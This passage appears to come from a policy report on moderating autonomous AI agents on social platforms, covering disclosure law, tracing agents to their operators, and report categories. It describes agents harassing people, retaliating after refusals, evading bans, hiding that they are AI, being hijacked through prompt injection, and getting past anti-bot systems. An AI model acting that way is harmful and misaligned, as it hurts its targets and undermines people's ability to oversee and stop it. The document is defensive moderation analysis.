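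The main duty falls on the provider, meaning whoever develops an AI system and offers it or puts it into service under their own name. Providers must design the system so that people learn they are dealing with AI by the first interaction, unless this is obvious. According to the guidelines, this duty covers social media bots, and agents must disclose both that they are artificial and on whose behalf they are acting. A provider that can't predict where an agent will meet people should build and instruct the agent to disclose that it is AI wherever an encounter is reasonably likely.

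Deployers, who use AI systems professionally, have a separate duty to disclose deepfakes and AI-generated text that informs the public on matters of public interest. This duty does not cover text that a person has reviewed and for which someone holds editorial responsibility. People who use AI only for personal purposes are exempt from deployers' duties.

Someone who runs a ready-made agent as a hobby therefore has few obligations under Article 50, even if they tell it to pose as a person. The provider has to build in the disclosure, but the operator may be able to delete it. OpenClaw is a harder case because its developers could argue that they supply only a component, since it does nothing without another company's model. Article 50 covers free and open-source AI systems, but not free components that do not amount to an AI system. If the developers are providers, their sample instruction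 never to identify as AI would be difficult to defend.

Platforms that only carry other people's content are not deployers. The Commission encourages them to preserve labels and help users detect AI material, but Article 50 doesn't require X or a Mastodon server to look for hidden agents. A platform that offers its own agent is a provider of that agent.

Under the guidelines, a company can't avoid disclosure just because an employee could have stepped in, but it doesn't have to disclose if a person properly reviewed the reply and sent it. People often approve an agent's actions almost automatically, as Claude Code's users did, so a regulator would have to decide how much attention counts as a proper review.

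Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (for small and medium-sized firms, whichever is lower). Anyone with grounds to suspect a violation can complain to a national market surveillance authority. The target of a hidden agent can therefore report it outside the platform, but the complaint would have to concern a provider, and the target may not know which product the account uses.

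Providers must also mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video in a form that software can read. Providers of systems on the market before August had until 2 December 2026 to comply. The duty to tell people they are interacting with AI had no transition period.

### California's bot law

California's *Business and Professions Code section 17941* prohibits using a bot to mislead someone in California about its artificial identity in order to deceive them about the content of a message. The law applies only if the aim is to encourage a commercial transaction or influence a vote. The person using the bot is liable unless they clearly and conspicuously disclose that it is a bot.

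The law would not cover most of the documented agent incidents. The agent that attacked Shambaugh was not selling anything or campaigning, and the iLands agents that sought money said they were AI. The law also requires intent, which would be hard to establish if an operator had never told the agent what to say about itself.

The definition of a bot also leaves out some agents. The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 17940* covers only automated accounts with no, or almost no, human activity. An agent that shares its operator's account and writes half the posts would probably not count as a bot. Platforms are exempt from the disclosure requirement, as the law firm Akin Gump explained in *California's New Bot Law Prohibits Use of Undeclared Bots* (2019).

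The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 410* (2025) would have extended the duty to all bots, whatever their purpose. A bot would have had to identify itself before any interaction and answer truthfully when someone asked whether it was human. The committee's proposed amendments put these duties on the person using the bot. The bill passed the Assembly but stalled in committee on 29 August 2025. It would have covered an agent that chats under a human name and sells nothing, but someone would still have had to find the person running the agent.

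## Technical and legal sources: tracing an agent to someone who can stop it

Suspending an account leaves an OpenClaw agent's files and timer in place, so within half an hour the agent may start another run, read the suspension notice and sign up somewhere else. To end the conduct, a platform has to reach someone who controls the software: the operator, the agent host or the company that provides the model.

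### Who can stop an agent, and how to reach them

| Who | What they can see | What they can do | How a platform could reach them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | The instructions and transcripts | Change the instructions, cancel the timer, require approval or shut the agent down | A linked personal account, or a contact given at registration |
| Agent host | The agent's memory and its use of the host's tools | Suspend one agent, take away its email or browser, or limit whom it contacts | The domain in the agent's emails, or a signature on its web requests |
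| Model provider | The requests and answers under a customer's account | Stop serving the customer | A complaint with the text and time of several posts, if the platform knows which model the agent used |

The operator has the most control over the agent, but the agent may read the account's mail. A platform therefore needs a second address that the agent doesn't answer, and it has to ask for one before anything goes wrong.

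The host is the best substitute because it can stop one agent without affecting its other customers. How easy this is varies by product. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 30 prominent agents and found documented pause or stop controls for 20. Four others, including IBM watsonx and n8n, could act on their own but had no documented way to stop them. Some business products only let a customer stop all agents at once. These controls are for customers, so a host's staff may have others.

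A model provider can cut off a customer, but the matplotlib operator had switched between several companies' models and could have kept going after losing access to one. The provider also has to find the customer. Almost all the agents in the index rely on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini models, so a platform that doesn't know which model an agent uses has few companies to ask. Each company would have to search its customers' text for a match, which is slow and intrusive, and a single short reply might match nothing.

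Referrals would also depend on companies answering. Of the 30 agents, 18 have a programme for reporting security flaws, but a harassing post isn't a security flaw. When Staufer and colleagues asked the companies to check their entries, 23% responded and four gave substantive comments. A complaint about abuse may get more attention than a request from academics, but a moderator shouldn't leave a post up while waiting for a reply.

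### Whether deployed agents identify themselves

The index also recorded what each agent reveals to the people and websites it deals with. For 21 of the 30 agents, Staufer and colleagues found no documentation that the agent discloses by default that it is an AI. Seven agents published their network addresses and a stable user-agent string, the text that identifies a browser or bot to a website. Six used strings resembling those of Google's Chrome browser and home or local network addresses, so their traffic looked like a person's. The company Browser Use advertised that its agent could get past anti-bot systems and browse "like a human".

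These figures describe documentation up to 31 December 2025, and nobody tested the agents' behaviour for the index. Staufer and colleagues summarise the first figure by saying that most agents don't disclose that they are AI, but an agent might do so even if its developer hasn't documented it. Thirteen of the 30 agents are business products, which generally leave disclosure to the customer. The EU's disclosure duty has taken effect since the cutoff date, and OpenClaw is not in the index. The findings are still a good reason not to make enforcement depend on agents disclosing that they are AI.

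### An identifier for each agent

A user-agent string can identify a product, but a moderator usually needs to find one customer's copy of it. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan et al., 2024) proposes giving each instance of an AI system its own identifier. An instance is one running copy, such as a particular chat session. The paper compares this to aircraft identifiers, which pick out a particular Boeing 747 and also lead to information about the model.

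For an agent on a social network, the host could assign an identifier when a customer starts the agent and attach it to the agent's requests. The platform would store the identifier with each post and, after a complaint, send it to the host, which would look up the instance and stop it. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) likens this to an operating system, which can restrict or close one program by its process number while the others keep running.

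*Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) suggests that an identifier could link an action to the agent's user, developer and deployer, and that only certain parties need to see it. A Mastodon moderator could then have a number that means nothing to the public, while the host keeps the name behind it. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) distinguishes local identifiers, which work only within one service, from global ones, which others can use from anywhere on the internet. An outside moderator needs a global identifier, because every host could have an agent number 12.

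An identifier helps only while someone keeps an accurate record of what it refers to. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* warns that attackers could steal identifiers or use them to target particular agents and their users. An operator who runs the software at home could also omit the identifier or copy someone else's. The identification methods that Staufer and colleagues found in use all identify a product rather than one customer's instance of it.

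### Signed web requests

Web Bot Auth is a proposed standard that makes it harder to impersonate an agent. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) sets out the September 2026 draft. The method uses a private cryptographic key to make signatures and a paired public key to check them.

1. The company or person behind the agent keeps the private key and publishes the public one at a web address.
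2. The agent signs its requests to a website and includes that web address and an expiry time, which the draft recommends setting no more than 24 hours ahead.
3. The website fetches the public key from the address and checks the signature.
4. If the signature is valid, the website can log, limit or block everything signed under that address.

A valid signature shows that someone holding the matching private key signed the request. According to the draft, it doesn't show who operates the agent or whether the agent is harmless, and an agent can abandon one address and set up another. An unsigned request proves nothing either, since most requests from people's browsers are unsigned.

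The main limitation for moderation is that a host may use one key for all its customers. A signature from ChatGPT Agent leads to OpenAI, and blocking that address would block everyone who uses the product. The draft advises against keys tied to one person, because websites could use them to track that person. A platform would therefore have to give the host the time and details of the request and ask which customer was responsible, or combine the signature with an identifier for the instance.

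A signature may also fail to prove what an agent wrote. The draft requires the signature to cover the website's name or the page address, but not the text of a post. Unless the agent had chosen to sign more of the request, anyone who observed it could reuse the signature on the same site with different text until the signature expired. An agent can also sign a digest, a short code calculated from the text, which would make the signature much better evidence in a dispute.

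Adoption is partial. At the end of 2025, ChatGPT Agent was the only one of the 30 indexed agents that signed its requests. A blog explainer, *web-bot-auth*, reports that Google is experimenting with signatures for one of its agents and that Cloudflare, AWS and Vercel, which provide hosting and security for many websites, can check signatures. The explainer gives 30 April 2026 as the date for submitting the finished specifications, but the September text was still a working draft.

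### Registration by an owner, and proof of a person

A platform can also refuse to let an agent post until a person has claimed it. On Moltbook, the owner claims an agent by posting from an X account, which Moltbook then links to the agent. When Meta bought Moltbook in March 2026, Meta executive Vishal Shah described the result as a registry in which agents are "verified and tethered to human owners", as quoted by The Decoder. GitHub's rule that a person must set up a machine account has a similar purpose.

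In early June, Moltbook's site listed 206,839 human-verified agents out of about 2.9 million registered, or 7%. Many of the others may have been abandoned, but moderators would have had no verified owner to contact about any of them. Even a verified owner may be hard to reach if the X account used for verification is a throwaway.

A personhood credential lets someone prove online that they are a real person without giving their name (Adler, Hitzig et al., 2024, *Personhood credentials*). In a typical design, an issuer first checks that the applicant is a real person who doesn't already have a credential. The person's device can then use cryptography to prove to a platform that it holds a valid credential, without revealing which one. The platform sees a code that stays the same on that platform but can't be matched with the person's codes elsewhere.

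By design, the moderator doesn't learn whom to contact. But if every agent account had to be backed by a credential, the platform could ban an operator without knowing who they are. Banning the code would stop the operator from returning with the same credential under a new username. The ban would fail if people lent or sold their credentials, or if the operator could get another from a second issuer that the platform also accepted. World ID, an existing service that Reddit has considered, has a similar aim.

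| Method | Use in 2026 | What the platform learns | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifier for each instance | Mostly a proposal | Which agent to ask the host about | Agents whose operator removes or fakes it |
| Signed requests | Some large companies | Which key holder signed | The individual customer; all unsigned agents |
| Registration by an owner | Moltbook; in part, GitHub | An account linked to the agent | Throwaway owners; agents that use an ordinary account |
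| Personhood credential | Limited, through services such as World ID | That a person stands behind the account | The person's name; whether an agent writes the posts |

### Agents run privately on open-weight models

Anyone can download and run the files of an open-weight model. If an operator runs one with an agent program on a home computer, no hosting company can suspend the agent, and no model provider receives its requests. The model's developer can't withdraw a copy already downloaded. None of the four methods forces such an operator to take part, although a platform can refuse accounts to operators who don't.

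The same freedom weakens measures developers build into their models. *Disclosure By Design* (2026) proposes that a model should always give an explicit answer when someone asks whether it is human, even when instructed to play a role. This would help the target of a hidden agent and override OpenClaw's sample instruction never to identify as AI. But an operator with the model's files could retrain it, and any operator could add a filter that deletes the answer before it goes out.

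The remaining source is the network address. If the agent runs on a rented machine, the address may lead to the rental company, which can switch the machine off. Meunier and Major caution that addresses on cloud services have several layers of ownership, so the registered owner may not be the company that deals with the customer. The address of a home connection leads to an internet provider, which will usually want a legal order before naming the subscriber.

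Researchers are also trying to identify agents that are not labelled as agents. *Whose Agent Are You* (2026) offers a framework for fingerprinting web agents, which means recognising them by technical and behavioural traces, as Li tried to do with posting rhythm. A platform could use a good fingerprint to work out which program was probably responsible, but if the program is free software that thousands of people run, any of them could be the operator.

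### Moltbook's liability terms

Moltbook changed its terms within days of its sale to Meta. *Meta Updates Moltbook Terms to Make Users Liable for AI Agent Actions* (Shapiro, 2026) reports that the earlier rules described agents as responsible for what they posted and expected owners to monitor them. The new terms make users "solely responsible" for their agents' actions and omissions. According to AIChief's *Moltbook's New AI Rules*, this applies to agents "whether they act autonomously or otherwise", and whether or not anyone intended the result.

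This avoids a problem with rules based on intent. An owner can't save an account by showing that the agent chose its own target overnight, so Moltbook can act without the agent's transcript.

However, the clause is an agreement between Moltbook and its users, so it probably doesn't give someone insulted by an agent a claim against the owner. The word "solely" also understates Moltbook's responsibility, since Moltbook gave agents a checklist of how often to visit and what to do there. If a badly worded line in that checklist led thousands of agents to pester someone, Moltbook would be better placed than any owner to fix it. The terms also allow users as young as 13, with parental consent for minors, so the person held solely responsible could be a child.

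### Amazon v. Perplexity

In August 2026, a US appeals court addressed a related question in a dispute between Amazon and the AI company Perplexity. Perplexity's web browser, Comet, has an assistant that can find and buy products in a user's Amazon account. According to *Tool or Intruder* (2026), a summary by the law firm Ropes & Gray, Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that Perplexity's AI products would not be authorised in the store. Perplexity declined to use a user-agent string that would have let Amazon identify and block the assistant.

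Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. On 9 March 2026, a district court temporarily barred the assistant. The court found that Amazon was likely to win because it had not authorised the access, even if its customers had, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026).

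The Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit vacated that order on 4 August. Its reasoning depended on how Comet works. The assistant sends screenshots of the user's browser to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions, but only the user's browser communicates with Amazon. The Act punishes "whoever" accesses a computer without authorisation, and the court read "whoever" to mean a person. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) quotes the court's description of the assistant as "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". The court therefore concluded that the user, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon.

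The court decided who had accessed Amazon's computers, not whether the assistant should have identified itself, so the ruling doesn't give agents a right to conceal themselves. The court left open other claims, such as tort claims, and noted that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. A platform that bans unlabelled agents in its terms can therefore still suspend an account for running one. In a comment on McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman asks whether Amazon could now sue the users instead.

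It is also uncertain how far the reasoning extends to agents that work unattended. Comet's assistant needed a user's direction for each task, and an agent that signs up for a site its operator has never heard of is harder to describe as the operator's tool for accessing it. A host may also be more exposed than Perplexity was. Ropes & Gray warn that the result could differ if a company's own servers contact the website. The Software & Information Industry Association, which supported Amazon, complained that the decision creates "profound uncertainty" about when a company that runs an agent tool is responsible for the tool's actions (MLex's *Software group backs rehearing in Amazon case against Perplexity AI* (2026)).

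On 10 September, the full court declined to rehear the case. Everything-PR's *Ninth Circuit Sides With Perplexity Over Amazon* (2026) reports that the case has returned to the district court, where Amazon has since amended its complaint. The appeal concerned only a temporary order, so there is no final judgment on any of the claims.

### Objections to holding operators liable

Moltbook's terms and the Ninth Circuit's reasoning both place responsibility on the person using the agent. An objection is that this person may not have foreseen what the agent did. Someone who sets up an agent to fix software bugs, as the matplotlib operator did, could reasonably be surprised when it personally attacks a volunteer.

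If an operator didn't expect what their agent did, that is a good reason to reduce the penalty, but the operator should still have to stop the agent. The operator chose to let it post without approval and can change that in a minute, while neither the target nor the platform can. A platform could require every operator to stop the conduct and remove the post, and reserve longer bans for those who ordered it or ignored a warning. If a host gives its customers no way to stop an agent, the host should be responsible for stopping it.

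Some unforeseen acts are also the fault of someone other than the operator. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or message, and the agent follows them as if they came from its operator. Staufer and colleagues list documented prompt injection weaknesses in two of the five browser agents in the index. An operator whose agent posts threats after such an attack resembles someone whose account was hacked, and should be able to recover the account after fixing the problem.

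The objection from anonymous speech is strongest against public labels that name the operator. Someone who criticises an employer or a government under a pseudonym has the same reasons for secrecy whether they write each post or have an agent do it. Some investigations also depend on concealment. For example, a reporter checking whether a shop charges some customers more cannot tell the shop about the test. In the Perplexity case, the ACLU and the Knight First Amendment Institute, two civil liberties groups, urged the court to reject Amazon's broader interpretation of the hacking laws, according to the institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity’s AI Agents*.

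A platform can meet much of this objection by labelling the account as automated while keeping the operator's contact details private. But private records can leak. Moltbook's exposed database contained about 35,000 email addresses, according to the security firm Wiz. A platform that only needs to deliver warnings could store a working email address and no legal name, while one that needs to enforce bans could rely on a personhood credential.

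Operators also have a less principled reason to hide, since an agent that identifies itself is easy to block. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) argues that agents should have to identify themselves and the people they act for, and that platforms should have to disclose which agents they block and why. The disclosure duty makes the identification duty more reasonable, because honest operators will soon stop signing their agents' requests if a site quietly slows down every agent that signs.

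Publishing keys is a bigger burden for individuals than for companies such as OpenAI. In a July proposal related to Web Bot Auth, Singh (2026) points out that the drafts at the time assumed each operator would host its own key directory, although individuals run many agents. The September draft may help because it also accepts a key file at an ordinary web address, so a hobbyist could use a page on a shared site. Hosts could also sign for their customers, which would spare them the work.

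Unlimited liability for damages would be much more expensive than any of this. A student who runs a free program can't insure against everything it might post, and might give up a useful project that has never harmed anyone. More people could accept the risk of losing an account or permission to run agents on one platform. The administrators of a small server could start by asking only for an email address that a person reads and a promise to switch the agent off within a day of a complaint.

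## Comparing the evidence: which conduct needs its own category

An operator who has promised to switch an agent off on request still needs to know which conduct breaks the rules. Platforms disagree about whether agents should have their own rules. Some people would apply the same behaviour rules to everyone, others would add rules for agents, and a few platforms would rather have no agents.

### One set of rules for everyone

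Cloudflare, which sells websites protection from unwanted traffic, argues for judging visitors by their behaviour. Its *Moving past bots vs. humans* (2026) points out that there are "wanted bots" and "unwanted humans". A website needs to know whether a visitor is attacking or overloading it, and knowing that the visitor is software doesn't answer either question. Lee and Elmore, in *Unveiling good and bad behaviors on the Agentic Internet*, add that one visit can pass from a person to an agent and back, as when a shopper lets an assistant handle the checkout. A rule that depends on who is acting would cover only part of such a visit.

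The programmer Armin Ronacher made a similar argument in *Codeberg Divides* (2026), when Codeberg, a nonprofit that hosts software projects, restricted AI-written code. Ronacher wrote that if the problem was spam and heavy use of resources, Codeberg should write rules against those. Ronacher could no longer say what share of several recent projects AI had written, and expected the restriction to be hard to enforce.

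The main practical advantage of holding people and agents to the same rules is that moderators can act on what they see. It also means that a person loses nothing if moderators mistake them for an agent.

But Cloudflare's argument works better for websites than for conversations. Cloudflare sees no meaningful difference between a person and an assistant booking concert tickets, and the ticket seller may well agree. Someone who spends an evening arguing with a stranger on Reddit has more reason to care whether the stranger is a person. Behaviour rules alone also don't prevent a blocked visitor from returning under a new account with its reputation undamaged, which Cloudflare concedes can happen where access is decentralised and anonymous.

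### Separate rules for agents

X and Reddit already accept part of this position, since both require automated accounts to carry a label. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026) includes a procedure for checking an agent's conduct against a list of norms. Many of the checks, such as those for hateful content, scams and spam campaigns, would apply equally well to human users. An exception is the check for whether the agent misrepresented itself as human when it should have been open about being an AI, which exempts role-play that the user clearly requested. A reviewer who follows the procedure reads the agent's entire transcript, which a social media platform doesn't have.

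*When Agents Talk* calls for trust-and-safety systems designed for large populations of agents. It notes that an agent with tools and memory may read an instruction in a post and act on it elsewhere. A person who sees a stranger's command in a comment will usually ignore it, so a platform for people has less need to plan for this.

The best argument for separate rules is that an agent can misbehave while the person responsible is asleep, and can start again from the same files after a ban. A moderator who treats the agent like a human user may send a warning to an inbox that only the agent reads. But each additional rule about agents means moderators must decide more often whether an account is an agent, and they frequently can't tell.

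### Exclusion

In 2026, three platforms announced restrictions that look like bans on agents, but only the Chinese social platform Xiaohongshu (also called RedNote) based its rule on who runs the account.

| Platform | What it bars | Does it bar agents as such? | How it enforces the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xiaohongshu | Accounts that AI tools run, or whose public posts such tools entirely write and publish | Yes | Bans for accounts that AI fully operates; warnings or reduced reach for occasional use |
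| Codeberg | Projects that consist mainly of AI-generated code | No, though its guidelines mention agents | No routine scanning; moderators consider cases |
| SourceHut | AI-written code, tickets and emails | No, but most things an agent would do there break the rule | Honour system; suspension for misleading staff |

China Daily's *RedNote targets AI-run accounts with new governance rules* (Li, 2026) describes accounts on which software wrote the posts, comments, private messages and group chats to make them look like real users' accounts. RedNote still allows people to use AI as a creative aid. A second China Daily article, *Platforms tighten rules on AI-generated content* (Li, 2026), cites a report that operators use AI to make accounts popular, then sell them or use them to promote products. TechNode's *Xiaohongshu targets AI managed accounts in push to clean up content* (2026) reports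 that bans for fully AI-operated accounts are permanent. Neither outlet mentions an exemption for accounts that openly say an AI runs them.

Codeberg's members approved their restriction in July by 358 votes to 144. Linuxiac's *Codeberg Git Hosting Platform Bans Projects Mostly Written by Generative AI* confirms that the restriction applies to a repository's contents. Codeberg's *Protecting our FLOSS commons from LLMs* lists both projects that agents create autonomously and projects that people write with heavy use of AI as ones that may no longer be welcome. An agent that reports a bug in someone else's project doesn't obviously break the rule, unless that project has its own policy against AI contributions.

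SourceHut, another host for software projects, followed in August. *Changes to SourceHut's terms of service regarding LLMs* (DeVault, 2026) still allows users to have a model review their work privately, provided they write what they submit. An agent would break this rule by filing any ticket, and so would a person who pasted in a ticket written by a chatbot.

The case for exclusion is partly about money. Codeberg found projects with one developer and almost no users that consumed as many resources as some of its largest community projects, while the price of one type of drive had risen from €700 to €3,700. Exclusion also simplifies some cases, because moderators don't have to decide whether a returning agent is the same one they banned. Some supporters would still favor exclusion if moderation became easier. DeVault calls SourceHut's reasons "more about politics and ethics than anything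 else", with climate damage the biggest concern.

The main weakness of excluding agents is that it catches disclosed ones first. Wikipedia and mastodon.social each blocked an agent that had disclosed what it was, and an operator who expects disclosure to lead to a ban has a reason to conceal the next agent. SourceHut reduces this incentive by treating dishonesty as worse than AI use. A project that admits to using AI gets help moving elsewhere and no fixed deadline, while a user who misleads the staff faces suspension. A platform that allows agents could likewise give an operator who forgot a label more time than one who denied running an agent.

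### A test for a separate category

Common rules work well for visible misconduct, so they make a sensible starting point, with additions only where they fail. The following test is an original proposal based on the cases and experiments described so far, rather than an established standard. A type of conduct deserves its own category if at least one of these is true:

1. Existing categories miss it.
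2. Reviewers need evidence that the existing category wouldn't lead them to collect.
3. The sanction has to fall on someone other than the usual target.
4. The platform has to respond at a different speed.

Under the third condition, only differences specific to one type of conduct should count towards a category. Otherwise everything an agent does would justify a separate category, because there is nearly always an operator to contact. Platforms can handle this with a single internal tag, "agent suspected", as the reviewer's cue to look for the operator's address. Existing terms may already allow a sanction against the operator. GitHub, for example, defines a "user" to include whoever directs the use of an account.

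A category in the platform's records doesn't have to appear in the report menu. A menu option is worth adding when users can notice something the platform would otherwise miss and describe it well enough for a reviewer to check. If an extra question on an existing form would collect the same information, the question is better.

### Undisclosed autonomy, retaliation and ban evasion

Undisclosed autonomy passes the test most clearly. Many platforms have no rule against it, and even where one exists, the offending post may be harmless in itself. A reviewer needs to look at the account's logs, ask for a human check or write to the operator, none of which an ordinary spam report would prompt. Users can help by identifying the posts that made them suspicious. This conduct should have its own report option, but the platform should adopt a disclosure rule first, because without one moderators would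 have to close every report. The option should say "automated" rather than "autonomous", because users can rarely tell the two apart.

Retaliation needs only the harassment form with the extra question about a refusal, plus the agent tag to direct the reviewer to the operator. The Wikipedia dispute suggested that the rule should still require hostile conduct, not just a complaint.

Ban evasion by agents fits existing rules once the platform has decided who counts as the same actor. The most workable approach is to treat the operator as the actor and use the agent's memory and habits as evidence that two accounts are linked. An internal tag would let the platform count returning agents separately from returning people. Users who had trouble with the first account are often well placed to recognise the second, so a platform that already has a reporting option for returning accounts should keep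 it. A platform without one could ask about earlier accounts on its harassment form.

### Coordinated and parallel activity

Coordinated activity by agents with one controller also fits existing rules on networks of fake accounts. Parallel activity, in which agents with separate operators contact the same target, needs its own category. Each account may have followed the rules, the evidence is the total number of accounts contacting the target, and a suspension would punish operators who don't know about one another. The platform also has to act while messages are still arriving, because a decision two weeks later would come too late to help.

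An internal category is enough here because most senders and bystanders see only one message, and a person who receives forty will probably choose "spam" whatever other options are on the menu. If that person could attach several accounts to one spam report, reviewers would see the pattern.

### Bulk reports, runaway agents and hijacked agents

An agent can also misuse the reporting system. If it files 500 false reports, rules such as X's ban on mass reporting already apply, and the platform's logs contain the evidence. These cases need a faster response, because some platforms automatically restrict an account that attracts many reports. Staff should suspend any automatic penalty before investigating the reports. Bulk appeals are less urgent, since they mainly take up reviewers' time. An internal tag is enough for both false reports and bulk appeals. The sanction should limit the operator's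 use of the reporting or appeal system before it affects the operator's other accounts.

A runaway agent causes harm without hostile purpose, for example by misreading an error message and submitting the same form every few seconds. *Moderation by Interrogation* (2026), which proposes questioning agents to uncover their concealed intentions, acknowledges that its division into malicious and benign agents doesn't account for benign instructions that lead to accidental harm. Rules on volume cover this conduct, and an internal tag can record the cause. The platform needs to stop the agent within minutes but has little reason to punish an operator who fixes the fault promptly. Repeated accidents could justify withdrawing permission to run agents.

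The procedure for hacked accounts mostly works for hijacked agents, but changing the password may not help, because an attacker can hijack an agent without it. The attacker's instruction could be in a post the agent will read again or in notes it has saved. If the platform hosts the post, it should remove it, and the operator should remove the instruction from the agent's files before getting the account back. Operators could also falsely claim that their agent was hijacked, so a reviewer can ask for the page or message that contained the instruction.

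### Report wording, evidence and sanctions

Under this test, only undisclosed automation needs a new report option. The other types of conduct need an extra question, an internal record or a clearer version of an existing rule. The wording below is a suggestion that nobody has tested on users.

| Conduct and where it fits | What the user selects | Evidence | First action | Sanction target | Appeal |
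|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undisclosed autonomy: new option | "This account seems automated and doesn't say so" | Specific posts, account logs, a human check | Ask for a label or a check; limit the account only if the logs support the report | The operator, who must add a label or lose the account | A person reviews it, with an alternative to face scans |
| Retaliation: harassment, with a question | "Harassment", then "Had you refused or blocked this account?" | The attack and the earlier refusal | Hide the attack, keep a copy, contact the operator | The operator, more severely if they ordered it | A moderator other than the target decides |
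| Ban evasion: existing rule and a tag | "A removed account has come back" | A common owner, contact address or private details | Freeze the new account | The operator's permission to run agents | The owner can show that the operator is different |
| Coordinated activity: existing rule | "Fake accounts working together" | A common controller and deception | Collect evidence, then remove the accounts together | Whoever controls the accounts | Each account can appeal separately |
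| Parallel activity: internal category | "Spam", with space for several accounts | The number of automated accounts contacting one target | Hold further first contacts | Nobody at first; a host that ignores the problem later | A sender can ask for a held message to go through |
| Bulk reports or appeals: existing rule and a tag | Nothing; staff check the logs | Duplicates, volume and the share without merit | Suspend automatic penalties | The operator's use of reports or appeals | Staff still read the first appeal |
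| Runaway agent: existing rule and a tag | "Spam" | Pointless repetition and the operator's explanation | Pause the account within minutes | Nobody, if the operator fixes the fault | The account returns after the fix |
| Hijacked agent: hacked-account procedure and a tag | "Hacked account" | A sudden change and the source of the instruction | Freeze the account and remove the instruction | The attacker | The operator recovers the account after cleaning the files |

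### An invented case

Suppose a forum for amateur astronomers has five volunteer moderators and allows labelled AI agents if their operators provide a contact address. An agent called SkyDigest asks to post a daily summary of the forum. Priya, a moderator, refuses in a private message. Two hours later, SkyDigest publishes a blog post accusing her of taking money from a telescope shop and links to it in the forum.

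Priya reports the link as harassment and answers "yes" to the question about a refusal. Another moderator takes the case, because Priya is the target. He hides the link, keeps a copy, freezes SkyDigest's account and writes to its operator. He can't remove the blog post, but Priya can report it to the company that hosts the blog. The operator doesn't answer within two days, so the moderators suspend the account.

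On the third day, an unlabelled account called NightNotes repeats the accusation and quotes a sentence from Priya's private message. The sentence doesn't appear in the blog post, so whoever runs NightNotes probably has SkyDigest's files. The moderators freeze the account and write to the operator again. This time she replies that she was travelling, had never seen the dispute and has now switched the agent off. The moderators bar her from running agents for six months but leave her personal account alone.

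By then, 12 more accounts have repeated the accusation. Four of them registered from the same network address as NightNotes within a minute, so the moderators treat them as part of the same evasion. The other eight appear to have different owners, and the moderators find no common controller. Each has linked to the blog post once. The moderators don't suspend these eight accounts, but they hide the posts because the accusation is a personal attack whoever repeats it. For two days, they also review any post mentioning Priya from a new account.

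One of those eight accounts belongs to a man who joined six years ago and has never used an agent. He doesn't need to prove he is human, because the moderators hid his post for its content. Another member's post, which says that SkyDigest was useful and that Priya was too strict, stays up.

Existing rules on harassment and ban evasion would have dealt with most of this. The additions helped the moderators reach the operator, who ended the dispute, and kept them from banning eight people as a coordinated network. NightNotes had no label, but the new report option played no part because the attack was easier to prove than the automation. The moderators were also lucky that the operator answered. Otherwise, they would have had to keep closing accounts or start approving every new member by hand.

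### How many options people can use

When Bluesky offered six broad reasons for reporting, users filed 726,000 reports under "other" in a single year, according to Engadget's *Bluesky's 2024 moderation report shows how quickly harmful content grew*. Some of those users probably had a problem the menu didn't cover, and others may not have recognised the right option. Bluesky later expanded the menu to 39 reasons, partly to comply with laws such as the UK's Online Safety Act, according to its *Updates to Our Moderation Process* (2025). Users now choose a broad category, such as "Misleading", and then a specific reason. AlternativeTo's *Bluesky adds new moderation tools with expanded categories* (2025) counts nine broad categories.

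Adding categories to a reporting form may not make it feel like more work. *Incorporating Procedural Fairness in Flag Submissions on Social Media Platforms* (Shim and Jhaver, 2024) describes an experiment in which 2,936 people in the United States each reported one post through one of 54 versions of a form. The forms had no categories, nine categories, or nine with subcategories, and participants' ratings of the effort didn't differ significantly among these designs. In their suggestions, 90 participants wanted to select several reasons at once and 45 wanted a broader choice, but 73 wanted a simpler process.

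A text box made a clearer difference. On a seven-point scale, it raised people's rating of how fully they could express their objection from 4.94 to 5.67, and their rating of the effort from 3.66 to 3.86. That seems like little extra effort for evidence such as "this account said it was a nurse on Monday and a pilot on Thursday".

However, Shim and Jhaver asked how the form felt, and a person can find a menu easy and still choose the wrong option. In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026) measured accuracy by asking 450 people in Germany to report illegal posts under the correct legal provision. One group worked unaided, one saw a single provision recommended by an AI, and one saw AI-written arguments for and against several provisions. The researchers deliberately made some of the AI's advice wrong.

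| Quality of the AI's advice | Correct with one recommendation | Correct with arguments for several options |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 86.7% | 82.0% |
| Wrong | 46.0% | 74.0% |

The second design was slower when the advice was correct, with a median of about 3 minutes 56 seconds against 3 minutes 24 seconds. It didn't improve the explanations people wrote. Wrong advice did the most damage when it pointed to a closely related provision, and much less when it was plainly irrelevant.

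German criminal law is harder to apply than a forum's rules, but the result is still a reason to avoid several similar reporting options for agents. Users would easily confuse "AI-written post", "bot account", "undisclosed agent" and "agent spam", and AI suggestions could make the confusion worse. A single option that describes what the user can see should cause fewer mistakes. It could go under the broad category "Misleading", where Bluesky already puts spam.

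Extra questions can also discourage people from reporting. Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU Meta and TikTok found in breach of Digital Services Act* reports the European Commission's preliminary finding that Meta added unnecessary steps to its forms for reporting illegal content, though Meta denies breaking the law. The question about an earlier refusal should therefore be optional and appear only after someone selects harassment. The Commission also criticised Meta's appeals because they don't appear to let users provide explanations, according to Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA*. People accused of being bots need space to explain themselves when they appeal.

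### False accusations and misuse

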